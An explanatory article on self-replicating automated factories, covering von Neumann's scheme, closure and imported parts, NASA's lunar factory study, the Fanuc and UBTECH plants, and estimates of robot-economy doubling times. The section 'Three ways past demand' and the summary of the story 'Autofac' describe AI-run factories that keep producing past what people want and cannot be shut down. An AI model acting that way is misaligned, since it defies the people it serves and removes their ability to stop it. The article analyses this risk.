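# Self-replicating automated production: how a factory that builds AI-driven machines can keep copying past demand, and what limits it

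## What a self-replicating factory is

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can build another working set like themselves. The machines turn materials into parts, assemble the parts into new machines and put the new machines to work on the next copy. If they also do the jobs that people do in an ordinary plant, the factory can grow without hiring anyone. One factory becomes two, two become four, and so on for as long as materials and energy last. The time that the stock of robots and factories takes to double is its doubling time.

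In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin (2020) trace the idea of machines that reproduce to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over René Descartes's view that animals are machines. The earliest direct mentions they found come from opponents of that view, who thought the idea of a machine having offspring was absurd enough to refute Descartes. AI units have since brought the idea closer to engineering. An AI unit is a physical machine, such as a humanoid robot or a robot arm, that AI software controls. Older factory robots repeat fixed motions and leave the rest of the work to people. AI units might do that work too, including building more AI units.

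No fully self-replicating factory exists. In *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of the same history, Taylor and Dorin wrote that nobody had yet built a large-scale physical machine that reproduces itself. The self-replicating lunar factory that a NASA study designed in 1980 was never built. In some plants today, robots do part of the work of building robots, though people and outside suppliers still provide much of what those plants need. *Artificial life*, a short survey of attempts to build lifelike systems (Gershenson and Čejková, 2021), is therefore too strong, if read literally, in assigning factories where robots construct other robots to science fiction. Taylor and Dorin considered the remaining barriers technical and economic rather than theoretical, and expected significant progress to take several decades.

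### One machine or many

A factory can replicate itself without any single robot that can build a copy of itself. A lathe cannot make every part of a lathe, but about a dozen different machine tools can together make nearly all of their own parts, as long as people direct the cutting and do the assembly.

Living cells work the same way. Jun, Si and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* that the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, cannot build another ribosome by itself. Ribosomes are partly made of RNA, which is made by a different machine, RNA polymerase. RNA polymerase is made of proteins, which ribosomes build. Neither machine copies itself, but together, with many helper molecules, they produce more of both.

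The test is therefore whether every machine in the set can be made by some machine in the set. A factory may pass even if one of its robots cannot build another robot. Taylor and Dorin describe how such a factory might consist of thousands or millions of machines that reproduce collectively, but they note that few systems built so far, in software or hardware, work this way.

### Von Neumann's scheme

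In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machines that copy themselves. He concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. His starting point was that a machine seems to need to be more complicated than what it builds, because it must hold both the full plan of its product and the tools for carrying out that plan. If this were always true, each generation would be simpler than the last and copying would eventually stop, but animals and plants reproduce without becoming simpler.

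To show how, he imagined a machine in a reservoir where ready-made elementary parts float about in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part would do. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the whole field, set out the four pieces of the machine:

- A constructor, A, which builds any machine for which it receives instructions.
- A copier, B, which duplicates a set of instructions without carrying any of them out.
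- A controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn.
- The instructions, written f(A + B + C), which describe how to build a constructor, a copier and a controller.

The complete machine is therefore (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). It copies itself as follows. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the instructions and builds a second A + B + C out of the floating parts. This new machine is mechanically complete but has no instructions, so it cannot build anything yet. The controller then starts the copier, which produces a second set of instructions, and the controller inserts that set into the new machine and releases it. There are now two complete machines where there was one. (Freitas and Merkle have the copier run before the constructor. The result is the same.)

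The scheme fails without the copier. Jun and colleagues explain that the constructor would otherwise have to build the offspring's instructions by following a second set of instructions. The offspring would need that second set too, so a third set would have to describe it, and so on without end. The copier avoids this by reproducing the marks without interpreting them, so it needs no description of what it copies. The constructor carries out the same instructions that the copier duplicates. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin compare the result to a huge Lego kit whose manual is itself made of Lego, and which can read, execute and copy that manual.

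Biologists later found the same arrangement in cells. In the comparison Freitas and Merkle report, DNA holds the instructions, the enzyme DNA polymerase copies them, ribosomes and their supporting machinery do the constructing, and molecules that turn genes on and off act as the controller. The match is loose, since cells contain much more than this, but the arrangement works physically as well as logically, and cells have used it to multiply for billions of years.

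Von Neumann wanted a universal constructor, one that could build any machine from the given kinds of part. A factory that only has to reproduce itself needs much less, because it only has to make the machines it contains. But his scheme also omits much that a real factory would need. It assumes the parts are already available, and Taylor and Dorin note that it leaves out fuel and energy and has no provision for maintenance, so outside damage could easily disable the machine.

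It also leaves out a stopping rule. No step counts the copies or checks whether anyone can use another. After building, copying and releasing, the controller can begin again, and so can the controller in each offspring. In the reservoir, copying ends when the parts run out.

### Copying software and copying bodies

An AI unit consists of software and hardware, and the software can be copied much faster. At ten gigabits per second, a terabyte of software crosses a network in about thirteen minutes, and the original is unchanged. Self-copying software is also old. Taylor and Dorin recount that Nils Aall Barricelli was running self-copying patterns of numbers on a computer in Princeton in 1953. Freitas and Merkle describe how worms, viruses and other self-replicating programs later multiplied across personal computers and the internet. They found far less self-replication in hardware, where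 there were many proposals but only a few laboratory devices.

One of von Neumann's designs shows how quickly software can improve. Besides the machine in the reservoir, he designed a purely mathematical version, a pattern of about 200,000 squares on a grid that builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid. No computer of his time could have run it. Programmers first implemented a version in 1995. It needed about 63 billion steps per copy, which would have taken about two years at a thousand steps a second. With a better algorithm, a desktop computer now makes a copy in minutes.

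A robot's body can't simply be copied like its software. It needs metal, motors, wiring, chips and batteries, energy to make and move them, and a factory to assemble them. Taylor and Dorin list what else a physical version of von Neumann's machine would have to do: gather and store materials and energy, withstand disturbances, repair itself, and clear away or recycle dead parts before they clog the surroundings. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor still needs substantial resources, but the copier now needs almost none. Software without a body does no physical work, so a thousand copies of the control software and ten robot bodies make only ten AI units.

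Closure measures how physically self-sufficient a factory is. It is the share of the parts, materials, energy, instructions and labour needed for a copy that the factory supplies itself. Taylor and Dorin distinguish production closure, where the machine can build all its own components, from material closure, where it can also collect all the raw materials from its surroundings. They call production closure unsolved for physical machines in general, and full material closure "a distant dream". An imported part is a component that the factory cannot make and must get from outside. If a factory needs even one kind of imported part, its growth depends on outside deliveries once any stockpile runs out.

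Nothing has complete closure in the strictest sense. Taylor and Dorin argue that no system is truly self-reproducing, because copying always depends on suitable surroundings as well as a suitable machine. The more the surroundings provide, the simpler the machine can be. Von Neumann's machine needed a room full of finished parts, and a factory that started from ore and sunlight would have to be much more complex. A claim that a machine "replicates itself" therefore means little without an account of what its surroundings supply.

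### Copies and useful goods

Taylor and Dorin use three terms for self-replicating machines. Standard-replicators would produce only copies of themselves, maker-replicators would also manufacture goods for people, and evo-replicators would produce copies that vary and evolve. Designers of maker-replicators generally regard evolution as a hazard to prevent. Replicators range in size from molecules to whole industrial plants, and molecular replicators raise control problems of their own.

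Von Neumann's scheme needs only a small change to make useful products. The instructions must also describe another machine, D, such as a water pump. In Freitas and Merkle's version, the constructor follows these longer instructions to build a pump along with the second constructor, copier and controller, and the copier duplicates the instructions for the offspring. The offspring is a replicator with a pump attached, and it passes the pump's description on in turn. A copying error in the description of D can change the product in every later generation without stopping reproduction, whereas an error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually be fatal.

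A maker-replicator is economically attractive because whoever commissions it pays for the first one, and after that the capacity to produce goods can double along with the machines. The factory's output can go to people as goods or into more machines and factories. The fraction that goes into more machines and factories is the reinvestment share. If a factory builds ten machines a year, sells five and keeps five for the next factory, its reinvestment share is one half.

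Maker-replicators serve people, so there can be enough of them. Demand is what people want and can pay for. Once the existing factories meet it, customers have no use for another, but the factories can still copy themselves as well as before.

### "Autofac"

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, November 1955) describes self-replicating factories that people cannot shut down. Five years after a world war, a network of automatic factories still makes and delivers food and consumer goods to the survivors, who want to run their own production again. The factories are using up the world's resources and take no orders from people. When a group of men destroys a delivery, the truck radios its factory and unloads an identical replacement. The men then pretend to be disgusted by the milk and write on a complaints checklist that it is "thoroughly pizzled", hoping that nonsense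 will force a response. The factory sends a humanoid data collector that can talk but cannot grasp concepts, and they fail to persuade it that the network should shut down. Next they set neighbouring factories against each other over scarce materials, and the factories go to war. The plan seems to work, but in the ruins of one factory the men find a hidden level still running. It is shooting out metal seeds, each of which will grow into a miniature factory. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that von Neumann's theory may have influenced Dick.

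### Three ways past demand

Outside fiction, production could pass demand in three separate ways, which call for different remedies.

One cause is a late signal to stop. Factories take time to build, so whoever orders them, human or machine, has to act on a forecast or a past shortage. If the signal that people have enough arrives after the next factories are under construction, the result is overshoot, which is production beyond demand because the signal to stop comes late or goes unheeded. Ordinary industries overshoot too, but delay creates a larger excess when the stock keeps doubling. A stock that doubles three more times after demand has levelled off ends up eight times too large.

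Production can also outgrow what people want even when demand signals are accurate, if the customers are firms run by AI systems. Suppose one such firm buys robots to dig ore and sells the ore to another that makes robots. Both have paying customers and full order books. When firms like these trade mainly with each other, they form a closed production loop, and its sales can keep rising even if people want nothing more from it.

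The remaining possibility is an AI system whose production target has no effective stopping point. Telling the system promptly and accurately that people have enough would not help, because the target does not refer to what people want. Dick's factories come nearest to this case. The survivors could find no message that would make the network stop, so faster communication would not have solved their problem.

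## How a factory copies itself, and how much of this is done today

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara spent about ten weeks working out for NASA how a factory on the Moon could build another factory like itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design. A spacecraft lands a "seed" of machines weighing 100 tons, which from then on have only lunar soil and sunlight to work with. The design is useful for thinking about how factories copy themselves because the team couldn't rely on bought supplies and had to find a machine for every step. A factory on Earth can skip most of that work by buying steel, chips and electricity.

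### One copying cycle

The cycle starts with robots resembling front loaders, which strip-mine soil from a circular pit around the factory, carry it to hoppers, and bring the waste back as landfill. A chemical plant separates the minerals and leaches them with acid to extract metals and other elements. The team estimated that a seed able to make 100 tons of its own components a year would weigh 63 to 146 tons, including 15 to 76 tons of chemical processing equipment.

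Next, furnaces and moulding machines cast parts from iron, aluminium and basalt, and lasers cut the ones that need a close fit. Assembly robots collect parts from an automated warehouse and fit them into subassemblies, and other robots check that each subassembly is sound and works. Mobile robots then take the finished pieces to the edge of the factory and install them.

Robots for assembly, installation and repair make up only about 5 per cent of the factory's mass in this design. It allots at most 1.15 tons to assembly robots and 4 tons to the mobile robots that install and repair machinery. Nearly all the rest is equipment for digging, refining, casting, paving and power.

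New machines also need software. The team estimated that a description of the whole factory, including maps of the site, would take 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), and thought this was probably too high. If a factory takes a year to copy itself, loading this much software adds almost nothing to that time.

Five paving robots lay the factory's foundation by using focused sunlight to melt the soil into flat basalt slabs, and the machinery sits on top. A roof of solar cells hangs three or four metres overhead and spreads outward as the factory grows. In the first seed, the roof weighs 22 tons and the factory needs about 1.7 megawatts of power.

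A factory of this design expands at its edges. The same study includes a second design, which builds complete factories at separate sites. Mobile construction machines carry parts to the new site, assemble and test the machinery there, and start it up. The parent factory controls the new one until the parent has built and loaded a control system for it. This version may need gigawatts of power, so each factory makes solar cells for the factories it builds, alongside its ordinary products.

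The team assumed one year per copy as a reasonable trial value, much as it picked 100 tons, and then estimated what machinery would meet it. This is a working year, which takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night. The first seed also spends a working year unpacking before it copies anything.

The team suggested that the best plan would probably be to grow until capacity matched current demand, then switch to making goods, and grow again only when demand rose. The people in charge would set this schedule.

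### What the factory has to supply itself

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information, and treat human supervision from Earth as a gap in information closure. Their scheme has no separate category for labour, though factories on Earth depend on people's manual work as well as their instructions.

A factory could in principle make everything needed for a copy of itself except the labour. Freitas and Merkle describe a prototype plant from Science Network, which sells small workshops built into shipping containers. According to the company, the plant could make more than 700 kinds of workshop, including ones that produce machine tools, ball bearings, generators and batteries. Freitas and Merkle thought it plausible that those workshops could together equip a second plant, with people operating everything, but found no published evidence either way.

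It is hard for a factory to make all its own parts, because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. If the factory can't make a certain valve, the designers can add a machine that makes valves, but the factory may be unable to make some of that machine's parts, which then require more machines. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts stays finite only if producing each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. Otherwise it grows without limit. If the average, *m*, is below 1, a design that starts with *P* parts ends up with *P*/(1 − *m*). The list doubles at *m* = 0.5 and becomes ten times as long at *m* = 0.9.

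A factory that can make every part needed to copy itself must also make enough of each part in time. If it can make only half the bearings for a copy each year, the copy takes two years, however quickly the other parts are ready.

Vontiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) argued in *Self-replicating systems*, a companion NASA memorandum, that closure, the ability to make every part, must be possible. Freitas and Gilbreath summarise their reasoning. If you took apart every machine in existence, you would have a finite number of kinds of part, many of them shafts, motors and wiring. Making them takes fewer operations than there are kinds of part, and those operations take even fewer machines. So a finite set of machines can make every machine.

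This is correct, but a finite set could be as small as a workshop or as large as a continent. Human industry as a whole is such a set, since it makes all its own machines, and it is enormous. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. For a self-replicating factory, that size matters much more than the fact that a closed set exists.

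Raw materials can be worked out more exactly. The NASA team used an "extraction ratio", the kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of machine it builds. For any one element,

extraction ratio = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

A machine that is half iron and one per cent copper would require about 4 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron, and about 750 to supply the copper. These amounts follow from the team's figures for soil from the lunar plains, 13.2 per cent iron and 14.4 parts per million copper, and its assumption that processing recovers 93 per cent of each. If the machine's other elements are plentiful, a factory that processes 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine reaches 99 per cent closure but gets almost none of the copper. It would have to process 75 times as much soil to get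 the rest, or else import copper or do without it. The lunar design avoids copper in its wiring by using aluminium insulated with spun basalt.

The team found the same pattern across whole factories. A factory using American industry's mix of 84 elements would need to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to reach full materials closure. The lunar design, with only 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms. But every mix the team tried passed 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, and the remaining few per cent required ten to a thousand times more digging.

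Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent parts closure, though these factories made goods and did not copy themselves. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. The NASA team's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to manufacture. The team concluded that full closure was achievable in principle, but that importing 5 to 10 per cent from Earth might well be cheaper.

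### Why the last few per cent decides the outcome

For a factory that stays the same size, that advice is sensible. For one that keeps copying itself, the imports become the limit.

Suppose a factory weighs 100 tons, makes 96 tons of each copy itself and imports the other 4. Each factory makes one copy a year, and suppliers can deliver a total of 40 tons of imported parts a year. The number of factories doubles each year from one to sixteen, and the last doubling uses 32 tons of imports. The next would need 64 tons, but 40 is only enough for ten copies. The number then grows by ten a year, to 26 and then 36. At that point, most of the factories could make the other 96 tons of a copy but have no imported parts to finish it.

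In general, the number of new factories each year is the smaller of two figures. One is *N*, the number of factories already running. The other is *I* / (*M* × (1 − *c*)), where *I* is the yearly import limit, *M* the mass of a factory and *c* its closure. Doubling ends when *N* passes the import figure. With the same 40-ton limit, different levels of closure give these counts:

| Year | 90% closure | 96% closure | 99% closure | 100% closure |
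|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 64 | 64 |
| 7 | 24 | 46 | 104 | 128 |
| 10 | 36 | 76 | 224 | 1,024 |

The columns are identical for the first three years, so an observer could not tell from the growth which factory had the better closure. After ten years, the fully closed factory's total is more than four times that of the 99 per cent one. Raising closure from 90 to 96 per cent lifts the limit from four new factories a year to ten. Reaching 99 per cent lifts it to forty, and full closure removes it. Each point raises the limit by more than the one before, but also tends to cost more.

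A stockpile only postpones the change. A thousand tons of imported parts would supply 250 copies, and the doubling factories would use them up in the eighth year. Suppliers could also expand, and on Earth they probably would if orders kept coming. But if deliveries grow by 10 per cent a year, the number of factories eventually grows by 10 per cent a year too, however fast they could copy themselves. Factories also wear out. If each lasted ten years, ten new ones a year would sustain only about a hundred.

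The example measures closure by mass, which doesn't show how hard the missing parts are to replace. A factory could easily get four tons of steel brackets from another supplier, but it could not easily replace a few kilograms of chips that come from a single source. Even at 99.99 per cent closure, the missing 0.01 per cent could be the processor in every robot.

### Metzger's case for starting crude

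Full closure matters, but Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, argue that the first factory should start without it. They would send the Moon a small set of machines that cannot copy itself and let it build up to closure.

They argue that because chip-making equipment is heavy and complicated, a seed that includes it would cost a great deal to launch, and much of the seed's work would go into reproducing that equipment. Leaving it out makes the seed far lighter, but the import bill then grows with the factories, as in the table, and within a few decades even the tiny chips become too expensive to send. They propose importing chips while the industry and the bill are small, and using that time to learn to make them.

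The first set weighs 7.7 tons and contains excavators, chemical plants, a metals refinery, a solar-cell maker, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth operate by remote control. It builds a second generation of machines out of poor alloys. These are two and a half times as heavy as the originals and don't work as well. Metzger and colleagues compare them to machines of the 1700s and expect later generations to advance from there to present-day technology. They argue that this should happen faster than it did on Earth, because the technology has already been invented and Earth can supply whatever the Moon cannot yet make.

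Imports from Earth shrink in stages, from whole machines to boxes of electronics to chips alone. Under the plan, the third generation gets 90 per cent of its electronics from the Moon, the fourth 95 per cent, the fifth 99 per cent and the sixth all of them. In the plan's equipment list, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 per cent. If that proportion held, the third generation would import about 0.5 per cent of its mass and the fifth about 0.05 per cent. These imports are well within the last few per cent, where closure matters most in the worked example.

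The industry can grow quickly or slowly in the meantime. In one run of their spreadsheet model, every generation builds as much as it can, which requires landing a total of 41 tons from Earth on the Moon. In another, the industry works at half speed and stays near 100 tons until it can make everything itself. This requires only 12 tons from Earth, but the industry ends up at 156 tons, compared with as much as 40,000 tons in the fast run. When the model leaves out chip-making, the mass needed from Earth grows exponentially.

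The closure figures are the weak point. Metzger and colleagues set them as targets of 90, 95, 99 and 100 per cent and calculate what follows, without showing that a lunar workshop could reach them. They accept that growth would have to slow if it could not. Much also depends on their prediction that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips, on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They plan to use chips less dense than Earth's, which should be easier to make. Their cost estimate also leaves out developing the technology and paying the people who operate the robots, so their claim that the plan is affordable applies mainly to the launches.

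They also avoid the word "self-replicator", because they do not expect each site to contain a full set of machines. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, as a few plants do for many industries on Earth. Closure is therefore a property of the network. A single factory can depend heavily on imported parts while the machines as a group need no outside supplier, as long as other machines in the network make those parts.

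### Fanuc: robots making robots in 1981

The NASA team proposed four demonstrations on the way to a self-replicating factory, and they make a good yardstick for real plants:

- **Phase A.** A robot assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then do the same, to prove that it inherited the ability.
- **Phase B.** The robot also assembles other useful products from supplied parts.
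- **Phase C.** The robot gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots. It must make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- **Phase D.** The system gets only ore and soil.

Vontiesenhausen and Darbro's memorandum laid out a development and demonstration programme of 20 years, which would have finished around 2000.

Japanese industry was already moving in this direction. Freitas and Merkle recount that a government-backed study of 1973–76 described a hypothetical factory where ten people would do the work of about 750, and which would be capable of "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". In January 1981 Fanuc, a maker of machine-tool controls and robots, opened a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots made other robots, with nobody present for one or two of the three daily shifts.

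The plant still needed people, even though those shifts were "unmanned". Fanuc planned for about 100 supervisory staff in the first year and 200 after five years, by which time it hoped to make $300 million worth of goods a year, partly with robots from its own line. That was less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary plant would have needed for the same output.

The plant lost money, and Fanuc eventually closed it. A new version opened in April 1998. In one part, a two-armed robot with a 3D camera and six force sensors assembled smaller robots, correcting its grip when a part was slightly out of position. In another, an automated warehouse system handled the assembly of larger robots. Freitas and Merkle call these robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts".

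Those two words leave out most of the copying cycle. The robots did assembly, and suppliers or other departments did everything before it. Freitas and Merkle's account of the plant doesn't break down who made the motors, bearings and electronics, or what the staff did during the attended shift, so the plant's closure can't be quantified. The plant only loosely resembles Phase A, because its two-armed robots built smaller robots rather than more two-armed ones, and nothing in their account suggests that the smaller ones built robots.

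Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese machine-tool maker, used its automated machining systems to make components for the machine tools in those same systems. This is closer to Phase C than anything Fanuc's assembly robots did, though it covers only some of the parts. Robots also contain a lot of wiring and many sensors, and when Freitas and Merkle were writing in 2004, wiring, mounting optics and fitting sensors were still mostly manual across industry. Full automation usually cost more than automating only the steps that suited it.

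### UBTECH: humanoids on the line in 2026

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, started production at a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Its slogan for the plant is "robots building robots". *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026), a report for a Shenzhen news site, gives the fullest version of the company's account. The plant covers 14,000 square metres and mainly makes two product lines, Walker S and Cruzr. UBTECH plans a capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, with one coming off the line every ten minutes.

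Robots do a fair amount of the work. UBTECH's own Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots stack and unstack boxes, load materials and carry them around the plant. In final assembly, driverless vehicles, powered lifting aids and robot arms designed to work next to people move heavy parts into place around rotating work tables. Each new robot has more than 2,000 screws. An automated system supplies them, sets the right tightness and records the result.

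People still work on the line alongside the Cruzr robots, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, says that no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish, and that special-purpose machines, robot arms and human workers do much of the precision assembly. The accounts name only Cruzr models as workers, which Sözcü notes have wheels, while the two-legged Walker S appears as a product.

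So the slogan is true in a limited sense. Robots of a kind that the factory makes do some of the work of making robots, mostly moving things such as boxes. A full copying cycle would need a lot of this work. But the suppliers would be much harder to replace than the Cruzr robots, whose work people with forklifts could presumably take over.

Most of the complex parts seem to come from outside suppliers. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, UBTECH vice-president Pang Jianxin said in an earlier interview that "without the Chinese supply chain, mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult", unless the company gave up any cost advantage. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the parts that China's suppliers can provide. Bearings and electronics were also on NASA's 1980 list of vitamin parts, but the list of parts the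 Liuzhou factory buys is much longer.

The factory also makes mainly robots, but a copy of it would need robot arms, lifting aids, a screw-driving system, driverless forklifts, an automated warehouse and a building as well. UBTECH developed the plant with Siemens's industrial software business, which helped to build a virtual copy of the workshop for planning. That software may make a second factory quicker to design, but somebody would still have to build it.

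#### What "one every ten minutes" means

Ten minutes is the time between one finished robot and the next, but each robot may take longer than that to build. A bakery can finish a loaf every minute even though each loaf bakes for half an hour, because thirty loaves are in the oven at once.

UBTECH finishes a robot every ten minutes, but each robot takes much longer than that to make. Global Times reports that every finished robot goes through more than four hours of testing, so at least 24 must be under test at any moment. A single workstation would have to drive more than three screws a second to fit all 2,000 into ten minutes, so the work has to be spread over many stations, with many half-built robots on the floor. Suppliers also take weeks or months to make the motors and chips, and a full copying time would have to include this. The ten-minute figure therefore cannot serve as a doubling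 time, which is how long the factory would take to produce everything in another factory, something it can't do at present.

The rate of one robot every ten minutes is also a design figure. 张 and 刘 attribute it to the planned pace of the line, and Sözcü warns that neither it nor the 10,000 a year is a promise of steady output. The state news agency's report, *广西柳州：万台级工业人形机器人超级智慧工厂投产* (覃, 谢 and colleagues, 2026), says the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes, without that caution. Running around the clock at that rate, the line would make 52,560 robots a year. Making 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or some 208 eight-hour days. Unless "more than 10,000" means several times more, UBTECH seems to be planning for roughly one shift a day, or for long stretches below full speed.

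The company's announcement, as relayed in these reports, omits the figures needed to tell how much of the cycle the robots have taken over: the number of people on a shift, the split of working hours between people and machines, the share of parts made in-house, and the number of robots the line has finished. The plant was less than a month old at the start of October 2026, so there was little output to report. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Gasgoo, so the planned capacity is far above what the company had been selling.

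By NASA's phases, Liuzhou does not pass Phase A, because people take part in the assembly and nobody has shown one of the resulting robots building another. It does go beyond Fanuc in one respect, since the Cruzr robots are mobile and cope with shifted boxes and changing stacks, while older factory robots needed everything in its place. That could matter a good deal for labour closure, because so much factory labour is dealing with things that are slightly out of place, but it does little for parts, materials or energy.

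### Musk's claim for Optimus

In February 2026 Elon Musk claimed that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, would be the first von Neumann machine. Whether that could come true depends on what has to be in the reservoir of materials it builds from.

To meet von Neumann's standard, which allows finished parts to be supplied, Optimus would have to pass Phase A by building another Optimus that could do the same. That would be a considerable achievement for a humanoid robot, but calling it the "first" would be open to dispute, since Freitas and Merkle credit Fanuc's robots with something close to it in 1998. Tesla would also still depend heavily on its suppliers. In the worked example, a robot that does all the assembly but makes none of the parts has a closure near zero by mass, and the number of copies depends entirely on deliveries of parts.

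The claim is much stronger if the machine has to start from ore and sunlight, and Optimus could not meet it alone. A humanoid robot has no furnace, acid plant or lithography machine. It would have to build and run them, as the robots in Metzger's plan do over six generations with help from Earth. The whole industry would then be copying itself, with Optimus as its workforce. Humanoid robots might do that work well, but they would still need the other equipment. Assembly robots and mobile robots made up only about 5 tons of NASA's 100-ton seed.

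## How fast the copies could multiply

NASA's lunar team assumed a copying time of one year. Later writers instead calculate, from current industrial output, how long industry's machines would take to produce their own equivalent if AI units did all the work. Most of their answers lie between four months and a few years. Differences within that range compound, so over ten years a stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every three years grows only tenfold.

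### From yearly output to doubling time

Let *K* be the value of all the machines and buildings in a self-replicating factory, or in a whole economy of such factories. Let *Y* be the value of the new machines and buildings they make in a year. If the new equipment stands idle until there is enough for a complete second set, output stays constant and the doubling time is *K*/*Y*. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows like savings at compound interest, and

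doubling time = ln 2 × *K*/*Y* ≈ 0.69 × *K*/*Y*.

A factory worth $10 million that makes $5 million of equipment a year doubles in two years if the new equipment sits idle until a full copy is finished, and in just under 17 months if each new piece starts producing more equipment as soon as it is built.

Both versions assume that nothing wears out and that people take none of the output. If a share *s* of the output is reinvested and a fraction *d* of the equipment wears out each year, the growth rate falls from *Y*/*K* to *sY*/*K* − *d*. For example, if people take half the output of the $10 million factory and 5 per cent of its equipment wears out each year, growth drops from 50 to 20 per cent a year, and the doubling time rises to about three and a half years.

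### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, makes two estimates of this kind. Davidson and Hadshar, who call the note rough, assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which in 2022 had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added (the value of what factories make minus the materials and services they buy). Their note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since Damon Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which draws on the same government accounts, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to value added, which gives a doubling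 time of 2.1 years, or 1.4 with continuous reinvestment. Davidson and Hadshar use the calculation without continuous reinvestment and round the result to about two years.

They then adjust this figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the figure ignores the cost of labour, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, though robots should be cheaper. But factories without workers can run day and night, which they think outweighs the cost of labour. They also expect AI management to make the same machines two to four times as productive. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

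The adjustment for AI management accounts for most of the change in the first estimate, and it looks generous. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that top firms are about three times as productive as the average one, but Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites official statistics in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets only about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the spread between good and bad plants to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management. Using those figures, the first estimate would stay much closer to its unadjusted value.

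For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do any physical task. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months.

That price includes only a small charge for using an existing factory, but a growing population of robots needs new factories. If owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, a robot population that doubles every year must recover it in one, so the charge is ten times as large. The effect depends on the factory's share of a robot's price, which the note doesn't estimate. A robot would take 13 months to repay its own cost and its share of new factories if that share is a fifth, 19 months if it is half, and about two years if it is the whole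 price. Davidson and Hadshar also expect steep extra costs for building factories in weeks instead of a year or two. They raise the estimate to between one and two years for these factory costs, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might be half the cost of a robot. They give this method less weight than the first.

The note's summary table inverts both ratios, dividing yearly output by cost. For manufacturing that would give 0.48, which is a yearly growth rate rather than a time. The calculations divide the right way. More importantly, Davidson and Hadshar write in the main text that doubling might take "on the order of a year", but conclude in the appendix that it would take "a few years", after pointing out that people and existing factories would help at first and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every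 two years. They don't explain the change.

### Following the whole supply chain

Manufacturing can't double by itself. It depends on mines, power stations and railways, which have equipment of their own, and much of what it makes today is food, medicine and other consumer goods. Binder's series accounts for this with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining goes into each dollar of aluminium.

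*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. Binder replaces the workers with $30,000 robots and the computing power to run them, and sets consumption to zero. He then looks for the mix of industries in which everything can grow at the same rate. This is the fastest rate the whole set can sustain, and von Neumann published the method for calculating it in 1945.

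The result depends on how much of the time the equipment runs. The middle column below assumes that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with ordinary stops for maintenance. The right-hand column assumes no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Each row adds to the one above, and the months follow from the growth rates he reports.

| What the calculation includes | Emergency running | No stops |
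|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

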